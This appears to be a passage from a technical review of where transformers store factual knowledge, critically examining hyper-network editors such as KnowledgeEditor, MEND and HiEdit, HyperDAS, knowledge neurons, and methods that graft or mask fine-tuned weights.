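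Multiplying each gradient by its weight removes the dependence on scale, as the table shows, but the two products are equal for every choice of a and b, because both equal the output times the slope of the loss with respect to the output. Similarly, the sum of gradient times weight over all the entries of a query matrix (and any biases) equals the sum for its key matrix. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves a broader version for networks with functions like ReLU, in which the total over the weights into a neuron equals the total over the weights out of it. In a simple network without biases, every layer therefore has the same total, so larger layers have a lower average per weight only because they have more weights. In transformers with GELU, the equality across layers doesn't hold exactly, but the equality between queries and keys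 does.

Multiplying the overall size of a matrix by the overall size of its gradient avoids both problems. Kim found that this score gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in every test. It also doesn't force a tie between matrices, because it ignores the angle between the weights and the gradient. But Kim warns that a score can be stable under rescaling and still select the wrong components.

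Rescaling is a serious objection to treating size as importance in the 2021 heat map, but it probably doesn't explain why queries and keys received larger updates than values. Rescaling acts on matrices in pairs, queries with keys and values with outputs. If it reduces the change needed in a query matrix, it increases the change needed in the key matrix, so it can't easily produce large updates to both and smaller ones to values. The imbalances in ordinary models also seem to be mild. In eight public models that Kim examined, the larger matrix of a pair was at most about 1.4 times the size of the smaller. De Cao and colleagues describe the values in their heat map as normalised without saying how. If they divided each update by the size of the matrix it changed, the effect of rescaling would largely cancel out.

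### Why an editor might change queries and keys

The updates may be concentrated in these matrices for at least three reasons other than that the matrices control the fact. One is that the model can tolerate large changes to queries and keys. However W_Q and W_K change, the head still takes a weighted average of the same value vectors, so its output stays within the range of those vectors. Changes to W_V aren't bounded in this way. Some changes to W_K have no effect at all, because they add the same amount to every position's score, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. Since the KL limit doesn't penalise changes to the parameters themselves, large updates could build up in queries and keys because they do little harm there.

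The editor may also have shifted attention towards information that already supported the new answer, without having to add any, because BART already gave the new zsRE answers some probability. A heat map for edits towards answers to which BART gave very low probability would test this explanation, since shifting attention might not be enough for those edits.

A third explanation is that an edit to attention must change the queries and keys for a new value to take effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports attempts to install new behaviours in transformers by hand. Edits to attention channels succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 32% for edits to single units, because attention averages over many positions and so dilutes a new value. Editing the query and key along with the value solved the problem, because the head then attended to the right place. If this explanation is right,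 a large change to a query matrix would show how the editor made the new answer take effect, but the old answer could have been stored anywhere.

Even if the queries and keys controlled the fact, they might not store it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) shows this with prompts in which a false statement competes with a fact that the model learned in training. Multiplying a few attention weights by five, in two heads of GPT-2 and three of Pythia, was enough for the learned fact to win in half of the cases. Queries and keys produce the attention weights, so an edit to W_Q or W_K can make this kind of change. The intervention left every parameter as it was, so the learned fact must already have been in the model, and the intervention only affected which answer the model gave.

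The reverse also happens, when an edit in one place has its effect in another. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) measures how much each attention module and MLP contributes to an answer's score before and after an edit. The editors it compares include ROME and MEMIT, which write to MLP matrices. Yet attention modules in the middle and late layers supplied most of the increase in the new answer's score, and in GPT-2 XL the MLPs contributed very little to it directly. Attention presumably carried forward what the edited MLPs had written. Someone who looked only at which components promote the new answer would therefore pick out attention, even though ROME and MEMIT change none of the attention matrices.

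*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, makes a related distinction between recalling a fact and putting it into words. It hypothesizes that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact, while later attention modules read it out to predict particular words. To test this, it compares an edit to an MLP with fine-tuning confined to the query, key and value matrices of layer 33, where no weight could change by more than 0.001. According to the paper, the text generated by the edited models supports the hypothesis. The comparison changes both the region and the editing method, so it can't show that the region alone made the difference. Still, the hypothesis explains how an attention edit could succeed on the test question without changing what the model knows about the subject.

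### The missing controls

De Cao and colleagues did not run the controls that could separate these explanations. Training the same editor several times from different random starting points would have shown whether it settles on queries and keys every time. It would also have provided a baseline for the cosine of 0.183. If two runs with identical training data produced updates no more similar than that, the paraphrases would have made no difference to the direction of the updates.

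Training a second editor to change only the query and key matrices would have shown whether changes there are enough to edit a fact, and training a third to change only the other matrices would have shown whether they are necessary. Editors limited to randomly chosen matrices of the same number and size would have shown whether queries and keys work better than an arbitrary choice. Kim's rescaling also suggests training the editor on a rescaled copy of BART that gives identical answers. If the heat map changed, a difference in knowledge between the two copies could not be the cause.

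Later work provides some of this evidence, although none of it was designed to test the 2021 heat map. The most direct result comes from Mitchell and colleagues, whose restricted version of KnowledgeEditor edited BART successfully by changing only MLP matrices. The editor therefore didn't need to change queries and keys to change answers, though changing them may still have helped. Mitchell and colleagues also tried their own editor, MEND, on the four attention matrices of each block instead of the two MLP matrices, and performance generally fell. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention stores the facts, but MEND is a different editor and they ran this comparison on other models.

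Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, tested confinement far more widely. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 zsRE edits, one location at a time. In Llama 3 8B they tried 160 locations: each of the 32 layers as a whole, its attention module, its MLP, and each of two MLP matrices. Almost all the edits succeeded at nearly every location in every model. Edits to early layers carried over best to rewordings, while edits to single MLP matrices did the least damage to the model's general abilities. Yang and colleagues conclude that the capacity to acquire knowledge is spread widely through the model. If so, an editor that isn't confined to one location could make successful edits in many places, and where it makes them will depend on what else its training rewards.

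## Later hyper-networks that choose where to edit

KnowledgeEditor could change nearly every weight matrix, but its design did not require it to select among them. MEND, the best-known editor to follow it, provides even less evidence about where knowledge is stored, because its designers chose which layers to edit before training it. Some newer systems use a hyper-network trained to explicitly select which matrices, neurons or text positions to edit, and researchers can compare its selections with random ones.

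### How MEND turns a gradient into an edit

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) takes the gradient as input, which is difficult because gradients are so large. The gradient for a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix has 100 million entries. Suppose an editor used a linear map to turn this gradient into two vectors of length 10,000, whose outer product would be the update. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that such a map needs 2d³ parameters for a d-by-d matrix, or two trillion here.

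The gradient for a single token has a simple structure that makes this unnecessary. The matrix W receives an input vector u and produces the output Wu. Let δ be the error vector, which records how fast the loss changes with each entry of that output. The gradient is then

∇L = δuᵀ

The gradient for a single token is an outer product of two vectors, so the 20,000 numbers in those vectors determine all 100 million of its entries. For a text with several tokens, the gradient is the sum of one such product per token.

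MEND's hyper-network transforms u and δ into two new vectors, ũ and δ̃, and the edited matrix is

W̃ = W − α Σ δ̃ũᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens and α is a step size that MEND learns for each matrix. A full linear map from one pair of vectors to the other would need 400 million parameters. MEND uses two layers with a narrow bottleneck in each, so a bottleneck of width 100 would bring the total down to about 8 million. Matrices of the same shape also share a hyper-network, apart from some scaling factors and offsets specific to each layer.

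When the edited matrix receives another input x, the edit adds −αδ̃(ũ·x) to its output, so ũ determines which inputs trigger the edit and δ̃ determines what the edit adds. Suppose the input is (1, 1) for Paris and (1, 0) for Marseille. A plain gradient step uses ũ = (1, 1), which gives dot products of 2 and 1, so Marseille's output changes half as much as Paris's. If MEND replaces ũ with (0, 2), the dot products become 2 and 0, and the edit no longer affects Marseille. MEND's training objective rewards such changes because it combines success on a rewording of the question with a KL penalty on an unrelated one. MEND could edit component B of the toy model in this way, even though B never supplied the country.

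MEND also relies heavily on starting from the gradient. Before training, its hyper-network returns the normalised gradient vectors unchanged, and it learns to adjust them during training. When Mitchell and colleagues started from random weights instead, edit success on distilGPT-2, a small text-generating model, fell from 0.86 to 0.27.

### What fixed layers leave untested

In the same tests, MEND and KnowledgeEditor could both edit only the MLPs in the last few layers, so MEND's updates can't show whether editing an earlier layer would have worked better. Mitchell and colleagues don't report the learned step sizes, which might have shown which of the permitted layers MEND used most. But a step size would be hard to interpret alone, since the hyper-network also controls the lengths of the vectors that the step size multiplies.

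Mitchell and colleagues did compare editing MLPs with editing attention in the same layers. When MEND edited attention instead of MLPs, edit success fell from 0.88 to 0.54 on GPT-J, but only from 0.89 to 0.78 on the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. They note that this fits earlier research suggesting that MLPs in later layers store high-level concepts, but they also suggest a simpler explanation, that the MLPs have more parameters. In a standard transformer of width d, the two MLP matrices in a layer have 8d² entries and the four attention matrices have 4d², so MEND had half as many parameters to work with in attention. Comparing equal numbers of parameters would help to decide between the two explanations.

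*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) trains a version of MEND to make new information usable in further reasoning, and compares edits at different depths. For example, after an edit inserts the statement that Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S., the model should be able to name the currency of the country where he was born. In a 28-layer model from the Qwen family, editing layers 18 to 22 gave a score of 56.7 out of 100 on such questions, compared with 41.2 for the top five layers and 64.0 for the whole upper half of the model.

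Adam Jacobson is invented, so the model can't have stored his birthplace, and the advantage of editing the lower layers must have another cause. Perhaps the new information has to enter the residual stream early enough for later layers to look up the currency. Plain MEND, which learns only to carry an edit over to rewordings, scored higher when it edited the top three layers (12.3) than when it edited the lower layers 18 to 22 (9.1), although the two versions also had different training data. The best layers to edit may therefore depend on what the model has to do with the new information.

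Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, insert knowledge by using hyper-networks to generate adapters, which are small additions to a frozen model's matrices. They study the effects of the hyper-network's width and depth, the size of the language model and the number of facts, but not the effect of where the adapters are placed.

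### How HiEdit selects matrices

*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make thousands of successive edits to one model. Such edits tend to damage the model when they all change the same matrices, so HiEdit selects a subset of matrices for each fact. This approach is based on the hypothesis that a model stores different pieces of knowledge in different layers.

HiEdit chooses between individual MLP matrices, although Wang and colleagues call this layer selection. Each MLP in Llama-3-8B has three matrices, called gate, up and down. For zsRE facts, HiEdit can choose from the gate matrices in layers 11 to 15 and the up matrices in layers 18 to 24, which make up 12 of the model's 224 attention and MLP matrices. Wang and colleagues chose this range because it had performed well in an earlier editor, RLEdit. HiEdit therefore could not select an attention matrix or any matrix below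 layer 11.

The first of HiEdit's two hyper-networks receives the input vector and the error vector for each of the 12 matrices. It compresses each pair, combines the results and gives every matrix a score. HiEdit selects the K matrices with the highest scores, with K set to 6, and a second hyper-network produces their updates. Wang and colleagues built two versions of this second network, one based on MEND and the other on MALMEN, an editor designed to combine many edits at once.

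Keeping only the top six matrices makes the scores hard to train, because a small change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the gradient is zero. HiEdit uses exactly six matrices when it computes the edit, but calculates gradients as if each matrix's place in the selection were equal to its score. This method, called a straight-through estimator, lets the scores improve even when the selection doesn't change.

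The reward for the first hyper-network compares the partial edit with an edit to all 12 matrices:

reward = L(all twelve) − L(selected six)

The loss L combines failures on the current and recent edits, disturbance to unrelated answers, and the size of the update. If the full edit has a loss of 1.5 and the partial edit 1.2, the reward is 0.3. Since K is fixed, the reward can influence which six matrices HiEdit selects, but not how many.

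The comparison with a full edit matters less than one might expect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded both hyper-networks for a low loss without the comparison, the MALMEN-style version did about as well on zsRE. The MEND-style version lost about three points of edit success and four points on unrelated questions.

### What HiEdit's selections improved

Wang and colleagues tested HiEdit on Llama-3-8B with 8,000 successive zsRE edits, one fact at a time. They measured efficacy (edit success), specificity (accuracy on unrelated questions), and how well the first 500 edits survived. Two controls changed a random six of the 12 matrices for each edit. The first used an editor trained on all 12, while the second also selected six at random during training.

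| Matrices edited | Efficacy | Specificity | Survival of early edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.58 | 38.64 | 38.26 |
| All twelve | 80.06 | 27.00 | 63.43 |
| Six with the largest gradients | 74.56 | 23.32 | 58.94 |
| Random six, while editing only | 81.00 | 30.32 | 69.72 |
| Random six, in training and editing | 80.12 | 33.60 | 68.03 |
| HiEdit's six (MEND style) | 83.58 | 41.75 | 73.73 |
| HiEdit's six (MALMEN style) | 82.10 | 48.42 | 75.16 |

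Wang and colleagues compare HiEdit with random selection and report that HiEdit scores 82.10 for efficacy and 48.42 for specificity. They say this comparison uses MEND-style networks, but the scores match the MALMEN-style version in their other results. The MEND-style version seems to be the fairer comparison. Its specificity is about 8 points higher than that of the better random control, while the gap in the published comparison is 15.

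A little under half of HiEdit's improvement in specificity came from editing fewer matrices, regardless of which ones. Specificity rose from 27.00 with all 12 matrices to 33.60 with a random six, and to 41.75 with HiEdit's learned selection. The learned selection also helped early edits survive, but it made much less difference to efficacy, which was above 80 even with random selection.

The edited model scored higher on specificity than the original, which scored 38.64. The test evidently checks answers against the correct ones, because the original would have a perfect score if the test measured only whether a model kept its old answers. Thousands of edits with short answers may have taught the model to answer in the expected format, which would raise specificity even if the edits also damaged some knowledge.

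Editing the six matrices with the largest gradients worked worse than editing a random six on every measure. This suggests that gradient size is a poor guide to where an edit will do the least harm. HiEdit also starts from gradients, but it uses the full input and error vectors and learns from the results of its edits.

The benefit of selection varied between datasets. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, the MEND-style HiEdit scored 66.53 for efficacy and 45.70 for specificity on the same model, compared with 66.35 and 44.79 when the editor changed every candidate matrix. With Gemma-2-9B on zsRE, selection raised efficacy from 69.11 to 82.12. Wang and colleagues report the random controls only for Llama on zsRE.

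### Whether HiEdit's selections follow the facts

Wang and colleagues also examined which matrices HiEdit selected for 2,000 facts. It chose layer 13 in over 88% of cases, which they take as a sign that this layer is central to representing knowledge. But HiEdit selects half of the candidates every time, so it selects the average matrix in 50% of cases. We also learn little about where the model stores a particular fact from a matrix that HiEdit selects for nearly every fact, because that matrix may just be a good place to make edits.

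The evidence that different facts use different layers is weaker, because it comes from only 32 questions. HiEdit tended to select layers 20 and 24 for questions about music, and layers 14 and 15 for questions about disease. If there were 16 questions of each kind and HiEdit selected matrices at random, any given matrix would have about a 4% chance of appearing at least 12 times in a given category. With 12 matrices and two categories, chance alone would produce about one such result on average.

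Even if the pattern holds up in a larger sample, it would have several possible explanations. The example music questions all ask about a singer's type of voice, and the disease questions all ask for a cause of death, so HiEdit may be responding to the wording or to the type of answer. The candidate matrices also differ in type by depth. All those in layers 11 to 15 are gate matrices and all those in layers 18 to 24 are up matrices, so a preference for layers 14 and 15 could equally be a preference for gate matrices.

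HiEdit's results support the claim that thousands of edits do less damage with some selections of matrices than with others. They don't show that the selected matrices held the original facts. HiEdit might, for example, be sending different kinds of edit to different matrices, so that the edits interfere less with each other.

A simple control would be to edit each fact in the six matrices that HiEdit selected for some other fact. Each matrix would receive as many edits as before, but the facts would no longer be matched to the matrices selected for them. If specificity stayed at about 42, HiEdit's advantage would come from using some matrices more than others. If specificity fell, the match would matter. Testing whether the selected matrices had supplied the old answer would still require removing their contribution from the original model.

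### Selecting neurons in a vision model

HiEdit chooses between whole matrices. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a much finer selection in image classifiers in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The task was to correct a mistake, such as labelling a volleyball as a basketball, so that similar images also get the right label and the labels of unrelated images don't change.

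Their hyper-network produces a mask that marks which parameters may change, and ordinary gradient descent then makes the edit. Training tests each candidate mask by running five steps of gradient descent on the parameters it marks. The hyper-network learns to produce masks that give a low loss after those steps, with a penalty for each marked parameter. This objective doesn't include unrelated images, so only the small size of the mask protects the model's predictions on them.

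Real mistakes were hard to collect, so Yang, Huang and colleagues made artificial ones. They pasted a small patch from one image onto another, which usually changed the model's prediction, and trained the hyper-network to find parameters that could be edited to restore the original prediction. The masks it used to select parameters also worked on real mistakes.

Yang, Huang and colleagues limited the hyper-network's choice to three MLPs. To pick them, they fine-tuned groups of three consecutive layers on 100 images of volleyballs, testing MLPs and attention separately. Editing the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting similar images and preserving unrelated predictions, while editing attention did more damage. The hyper-network selected rows and columns corresponding to individual neurons in those three MLPs.

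Its masks gave a better balance than two methods that select parameters by their gradients, and also did better than KnowledgeEditor and MEND. The comparison with KnowledgeEditor and MEND doesn't isolate the effect of location, because those editors changed the last three MLPs and also computed the update differently.

The comparison with random masks of equal size is more informative. Random masks were clearly worse only when the edit could change less than 1.65% of the model's parameters, about a tenth of the three MLPs. This makes sense if many neurons can carry the correction, because a large random selection will include enough of them and a very small one may not. A random control can therefore make location look unimportant when the masks are large, even if some neurons are much better places to edit than others.

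Yang, Huang and colleagues also found that masks for the same kind of mistake overlapped more than masks for different kinds. They measured overlap as the number of parameters in both masks divided by the number in either. Two random masks that each cover 5% of the candidates have an expected overlap of about 0.03. The lowest average overlap between different kinds of mistake was roughly 0.2, which means that each mask shared about a third of its parameters with the other. So the hyper-network repeatedly selected some of the same neurons for different kinds of mistake, much as HiEdit repeatedly selected layer 13.

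They interpret the fact that masks overlap more within each kind of mistake as evidence that the hyper-network finds the parameters needed for a specific correction. But the hyper-network's only input is the vision model's final representation of the image. Two pictures of volleyballs have similar representations, so the hyper-network would tend to give them similar masks even if other neurons could make the correction equally well. To test whether a mask is specific to one kind of mistake, one would have to use it to correct another kind and see how much worse the edit becomes.

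### HyperDAS and the risk of inserting information

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a hyper-network to interpret a model without editing its weights. It searches for the part of an activation that represents a concept, such as the country a city is in. The method builds on distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the residual stream and tests them by swapping values between two prompts.

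Suppose that the model reads "Vienna is in" and, separately, "I love Paris". Let h be an activation from the first prompt and h′ one from the second. The swap replaces h with

h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh)

where R picks out the chosen directions. If h is (3, 5), h′ is (7, 1) and R picks out the first coordinate, the result is (7, 5). When the model then continues "Vienna is in" with "France", the swapped directions have carried information about the country.

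Ordinary DAS requires the experimenter to choose the token positions. HyperDAS takes a description of the concept and the model's activations on both prompts as input, and selects the positions and directions. The experimenter still chooses the layer. On RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a swap changes one attribute without changing others, HyperDAS scored 84.7 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 76.0 for the previous best method, which always used the last token of the name.

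Sun and colleagues worry that such a powerful tool might steer the model towards the right answer without finding how the model represents the concept. For example, HyperDAS could read which attribute the first prompt is about, make a swap that changes the answer if that attribute is the country, and do nothing otherwise. This would score well on both halves of the benchmark without separating the country from other attributes, so they hid the part of the prompt that identifies the attribute from the hyper-network.

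HyperDAS could also blend activations from many tokens, because its selections during training are weighted averages. Sun and colleagues added a penalty to encourage one-to-one matches between tokens in the two prompts, and compared three settings of it. All three versions scored about 94% when tested with weighted averages. With no penalty, HyperDAS copied information from one token to most of the tokens in the other prompt. With too strong a penalty, it mixed all the activations together, which Sun and colleagues describe as closer to steering or editing the model. Both of these versions failed when the test required one-to-one matches, so only the version with the intermediate penalty picked out a definite location.

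As another safeguard, Sun and colleagues trained a symmetric version of HyperDAS that treats the two prompts alike, since a concept that has a location should be read and changed in the same place. This was less successful, scoring only 76.9, barely more than the older method. For city names with three tokens, the better-scoring asymmetric version usually read from the last token and wrote to the one before it. That may reflect how the model processes names, or it may be a trick that works well on the benchmark. In a late layer, HyperDAS sometimes wrote to punctuation in the prompt, which no one had previously known to store attributes.

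### Why the worry is greater for weight editors

HyperDAS can only swap in values that the model computed for another prompt. If a swap makes the model answer "France", the information about France came from the model's own processing of "Paris" in the other prompt. A weight editor has no such limit, because it is designed to insert new information that its user supplies.

Selecting a few matrices or neurons addresses one of Sun and colleagues' concerns. HiEdit and the vision editor have to confine each edit to the parts they select, while KnowledgeEditor can spread small changes over the whole model. But the selected parts can still be just a convenient place to insert something, and neither method includes a check that the original answer came from there.

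One way to test whether a selector's preference for certain matrices reflects where the model stores facts would be to train it on facts the model has never learned. If it favours the same matrices for these as for familiar facts, storage location can't explain the preference. PropMEND's results already show that the location of an edit can matter for facts about invented people.

Another option is to limit the changes the editor can make. Suppose a hyper-network could only shrink weights towards zero and had to make the model forget that Paris is in France while leaving other answers unchanged. It couldn't do this by adding an association between Paris and Italy elsewhere in the model. It could still succeed by blocking the route that carries the answer, so the weights it selected wouldn't prove where the fact is stored, but they would at least point to something the original answer depended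 on.

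## Locating knowledge with gradients, fine-tuning changes and learned masks

Researchers can also look for the parameters behind an answer without training a hyper-network. Some methods measure how sensitive the answer is to each parameter. Others copy parameters from one model to another, or search for a small set whose removal stops the model from giving the answer. These methods test different claims about storage, so two of them can identify different parameters without contradicting each other.

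### The size of the gradient

The method that needs the least compute ranks parameters by the size of their gradients on a chosen text. A large gradient means a small change to the parameter would noticeably change the answer. The method therefore tests whether changing a region changes the answer, but only for very small changes, and its ranking depends on how the weights are scaled.

Several results from this method concern passages that a model can recite word for word. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites work by Stoehr and colleagues, who found larger gradients in the lower layers for such passages. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that recited passages were also most sensitive to changes in the lower layers of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B throughout its training. Yet *Guess or Recall?* also cites an experiment in which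 switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation without hurting the model's performance. These findings are compatible because a change to a low layer affects everything computed above it, so low layers can be sensitive even if much of the passage depends on weights higher up.

*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) uses a more elaborate method, GRADIEND, that is closer to KnowledgeEditor. The method is used to find which parameters would have to change for a model to prefer a different German article in a given sentence. It compresses the difference between the gradients for the two articles into a single number, then decodes that number into an update direction. Like KnowledgeEditor's updates, this direction shows only where an edit could work.

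Small gradients can mislead too. In the toy model from the first section, component A adds 3 to the score of "France", which raises the word's probability to 95%. At that point, the probability rises by only 0.045 per unit of score. Multiplying this slope by A's contribution gives an estimated effect of about 0.14, but removing A lowers the probability by 0.45.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, avoided this problem by adding up the gradient along a path, a technique called integrated gradients. They applied it to the 36,864 MLP neurons of BERT base. For a neuron with activation w̄, the score is

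Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

where P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is αw̄. The path runs from zero to the neuron's actual activation, and Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

For component A, this score is 0.45, exactly the probability lost by removing it. The two are equal because the formula varies one neuron and holds the others fixed, which makes the integral equal P(w̄) − P(0). So although the score is built from gradients, it tests whether removing a neuron removes the fact. It also has the main weakness of removing components one at a time. If we include the extra component from the first section, which also adds 3 to "France", it and A each score only about 0.045, even though together they supply the whole answer.

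Some high-scoring neurons might respond to the grammar of a prompt instead of the fact. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues wrote each fact as a fill-in-the-blank sentence in about nine wordings on average. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then kept only the neurons that appeared in a minimum share of the wordings, starting at 70% and adjusting that share until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The final average of 4.13 therefore largely results from the procedure and isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

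Dai and colleagues found that two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09. When they selected neurons simply for being highly active, the averages were 2.85 and 1.92. Most of the knowledge neurons were in the top layers.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to the highly active neurons lowered the probability by 1.47% and 1.27%, respectively. These are relative changes, so zeroing the knowledge neurons would typically lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.355. The knowledge neurons clearly influenced the answer, but most of the probability remained without them.

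Dai and colleagues also used the neurons to edit facts. They changed each neuron's column in the MLP's second matrix by subtracting the old answer's word vector and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0.0% for the same edit to randomly chosen neurons. This control is weaker than it looks because a column affects the output only to the extent that its neuron is active, and a random neuron is probably almost inactive on any given prompt. Highly active neurons would have been a harder comparison, but the editing test didn't include them.

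In another case study, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" erased whole relations from BERT by zeroing the output weights of the 20 knowledge neurons that appeared most often for each relation. It measured the effect with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Erasing the place-of-birth relation raised perplexity on birthplaces from 1,450 to 2,996, but on other relations only from 120.3 to 121.6. However, the initial perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT barely knew the birthplaces before the edit. Later researchers have also challenged the claim that knowledge neurons store facts at all.

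### Grafting fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning offers a different kind of evidence, because the models before and after it differ only by what training changed. Almost every parameter moves a little, so the question is how much of the change matters. Panigrahi and colleagues looked for the smallest region whose fine-tuned values are enough to do a task when copied onto the pre-trained model. They solved

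minimise L(γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre), with at most s entries of γ equal to 1

where L is the loss on the task. Gradient descent can't switch entries between 0 and 1 directly, so they started from a guess, γ_base, which marks the parameters that moved furthest. They gave each parameter an adjustable number S and set

γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S)

The mask keeps the guess where σ(S) is near 0 and reverses it where σ(S) is near 1. Training lasted only 100 steps, to keep the mask close to the guess.

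Most of the experiments used RoBERTa base, fine-tuned separately on 13 language tasks. A region of at most 0.01% of the parameters, fewer than 8,500, was enough to recover roughly 95% or more of the fine-tuned accuracy on most tasks. GPT-2 small needed 0.05%. The table compares three ways of choosing a region of 0.01% (scores are accuracy in per cent, except for the last row, which uses the related F1 score):

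| Task | Full fine-tuning | Optimised region | Largest gradients | Random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| Whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

The "largest gradients" column uses the parameters with the highest Fisher information (the average squared gradient) in the pre-trained model. Panigrahi and colleagues call the overlap between these parameters and the optimised region minimal. On these four tasks, the two regions shared between a seventh and a fifth of their parameters, but chance would produce almost no overlap between regions this small. Gradients therefore did identify some of the right parameters, though on three of the four tasks they missed enough to make the graft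 much worse.

The optimised region was enough for the task, but fine-tuning's changes to the other 99.99% of parameters also had effects, some of them harmful. Fully fine-tuned models were overconfident. On single-sentence tasks, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy averaged 7.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the grafted models. After training on QNLI, the grafted model also transferred better to a related task, SNLI, scoring 80.1% compared with 62.1% for the fully fine-tuned model.

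### Whether a sufficient region is unique

More than one region can be enough to give a model a skill. BitFit, a method that trains only a model's biases, scored 92.4% on SST-2 and 87.8% on QNLI in Panigrahi and colleagues' tests, about the same as full fine-tuning. But when they copied only the biases from an ordinarily fine-tuned model onto the pre-trained model, the resulting model performed badly. Training only the biases could teach the model the skill, but ordinary fine-tuning had put the skill elsewhere. Similarly, a successful edit to a region doesn't show that the model stored the knowledge there.

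Whether a skill is compact also depends partly on how the model learned it. Models trained on a single task with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, had no small region that made a good graft unless training also penalised the total movement of the parameters. Like RMSProp, AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, which probably spreads the changes across more parameters.

Panigrahi and colleagues report that different training samples for the same task produced regions that overlapped heavily. This is weaker evidence for uniqueness than it seems, because every search began from the parameters that had moved furthest during fine-tuning. Regions for different tasks also overlapped more when their searches began from one shared starting guess. Running the search on one fine-tuned model from several unrelated starting guesses would be a better test.

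*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) provides stronger evidence that other choices can work. Its method, DARE, discards a random share p of the changes from fine-tuning and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). Models performed about as well even when DARE discarded 99% of the changes and multiplied the rest by 100. Suppose that 10,000 small changes each add 0.001 to a score, for a total of 10. A random 100 of them would add only 0.1, but multiplying them by 100 brings the total back to 10. Panigrahi and colleagues didn't enlarge the changes, which may be why their random grafts failed even with 1% of the parameters.

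DARE doesn't always work. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) applied it to the differences between the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of a model, and discarding just half of them destroyed nearly all of the model's language ability. Those differences were much larger than those from light fine-tuning, so enlarging a random half of them presumably did serious damage. Random selection can also work before training. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) fine-tunes a small, random set of parameters while freezing the rest, and still gets a model that performs well.

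*Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Keeping the fine-tuning changes only in attention's value and output weights recovered between 48% and 82% of the improvement in loss, depending on the dataset. Keeping them in the same number of randomly chosen weights per layer recovered between 26% and 61%. In every setting, the value and output weights did better than all ten random selections. The choice of weights therefore mattered, but random selections also recovered much of the improvement. The control matched the number of weights but not the size of their changes, which could account for part of the difference.

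### From skills to facts

Evidence about skills may not apply to facts. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, copied blocks of neighbouring layers from models trained to reason into matching models trained to follow instructions. They chose each block by comparing how similar activations were to one another across the model before and after reasoning training. On average, copying the chosen block raised accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points, while copying equally wide blocks that didn't overlap it lowered accuracy. Blocks centred on the largest weight changes did worse in all 18 comparisons, so the size of a change was again a poor guide to which layers to copy.

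In five of the six sets of matching models, the reasoning model was also better at factual recall, by 7.6 to 21.8 points, but the grafts didn't transfer this advantage. Evidently, a block can transfer some mathematical ability without containing the donor model's factual knowledge.

Nief and colleagues applied grafting to facts. They fine-tuned four models on invented film facts, such as which actors appeared together, and then ran each model with its original weights at some tokens and its fine-tuned weights at others. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge. Using them everywhere except those two places recovered almost none. In some cases either place alone was enough, so the model had two ways of reaching the same fact.

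Because the same weights process every token, these results show where in the text the model uses a fact, but don't yet show which parameters store it. Nief and colleagues narrowed the search by grafting single components. At the last token, the model relied on attention that had learned the form of the task and on MLPs in the final layers that had learned the relations themselves. The attention weights could come from a model trained on similar sentences that didn't include the facts in question, so they can't have stored those facts.

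### Masks that remove chosen facts

The previous section ended with an editor that could only shrink weights and so couldn't override an answer by adding a new one. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, built something close to this without a hyper-network. They learned a mask that sets some of a model's weights to zero, so that the model loses a chosen set of facts and keeps everything else. This tests the claim that removing the region removes the fact. The mask minimises

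λ₁L_suppress + λ₂L_facts + λ₃L_language + λ₄L_sparsity

L_suppress is lowest when the model assigns equal probability to every word in its vocabulary as the answer to a target question. L_facts and L_language are KL divergences that penalise changes in the model's predictions, L_facts on other facts and L_language on ordinary text. L_sparsity is the average of the probability-like scores for removing each weight, so minimising it keeps the region small. All four terms are needed in practice. Without L_facts, for example, the mask suppressed every fact written in the same format.

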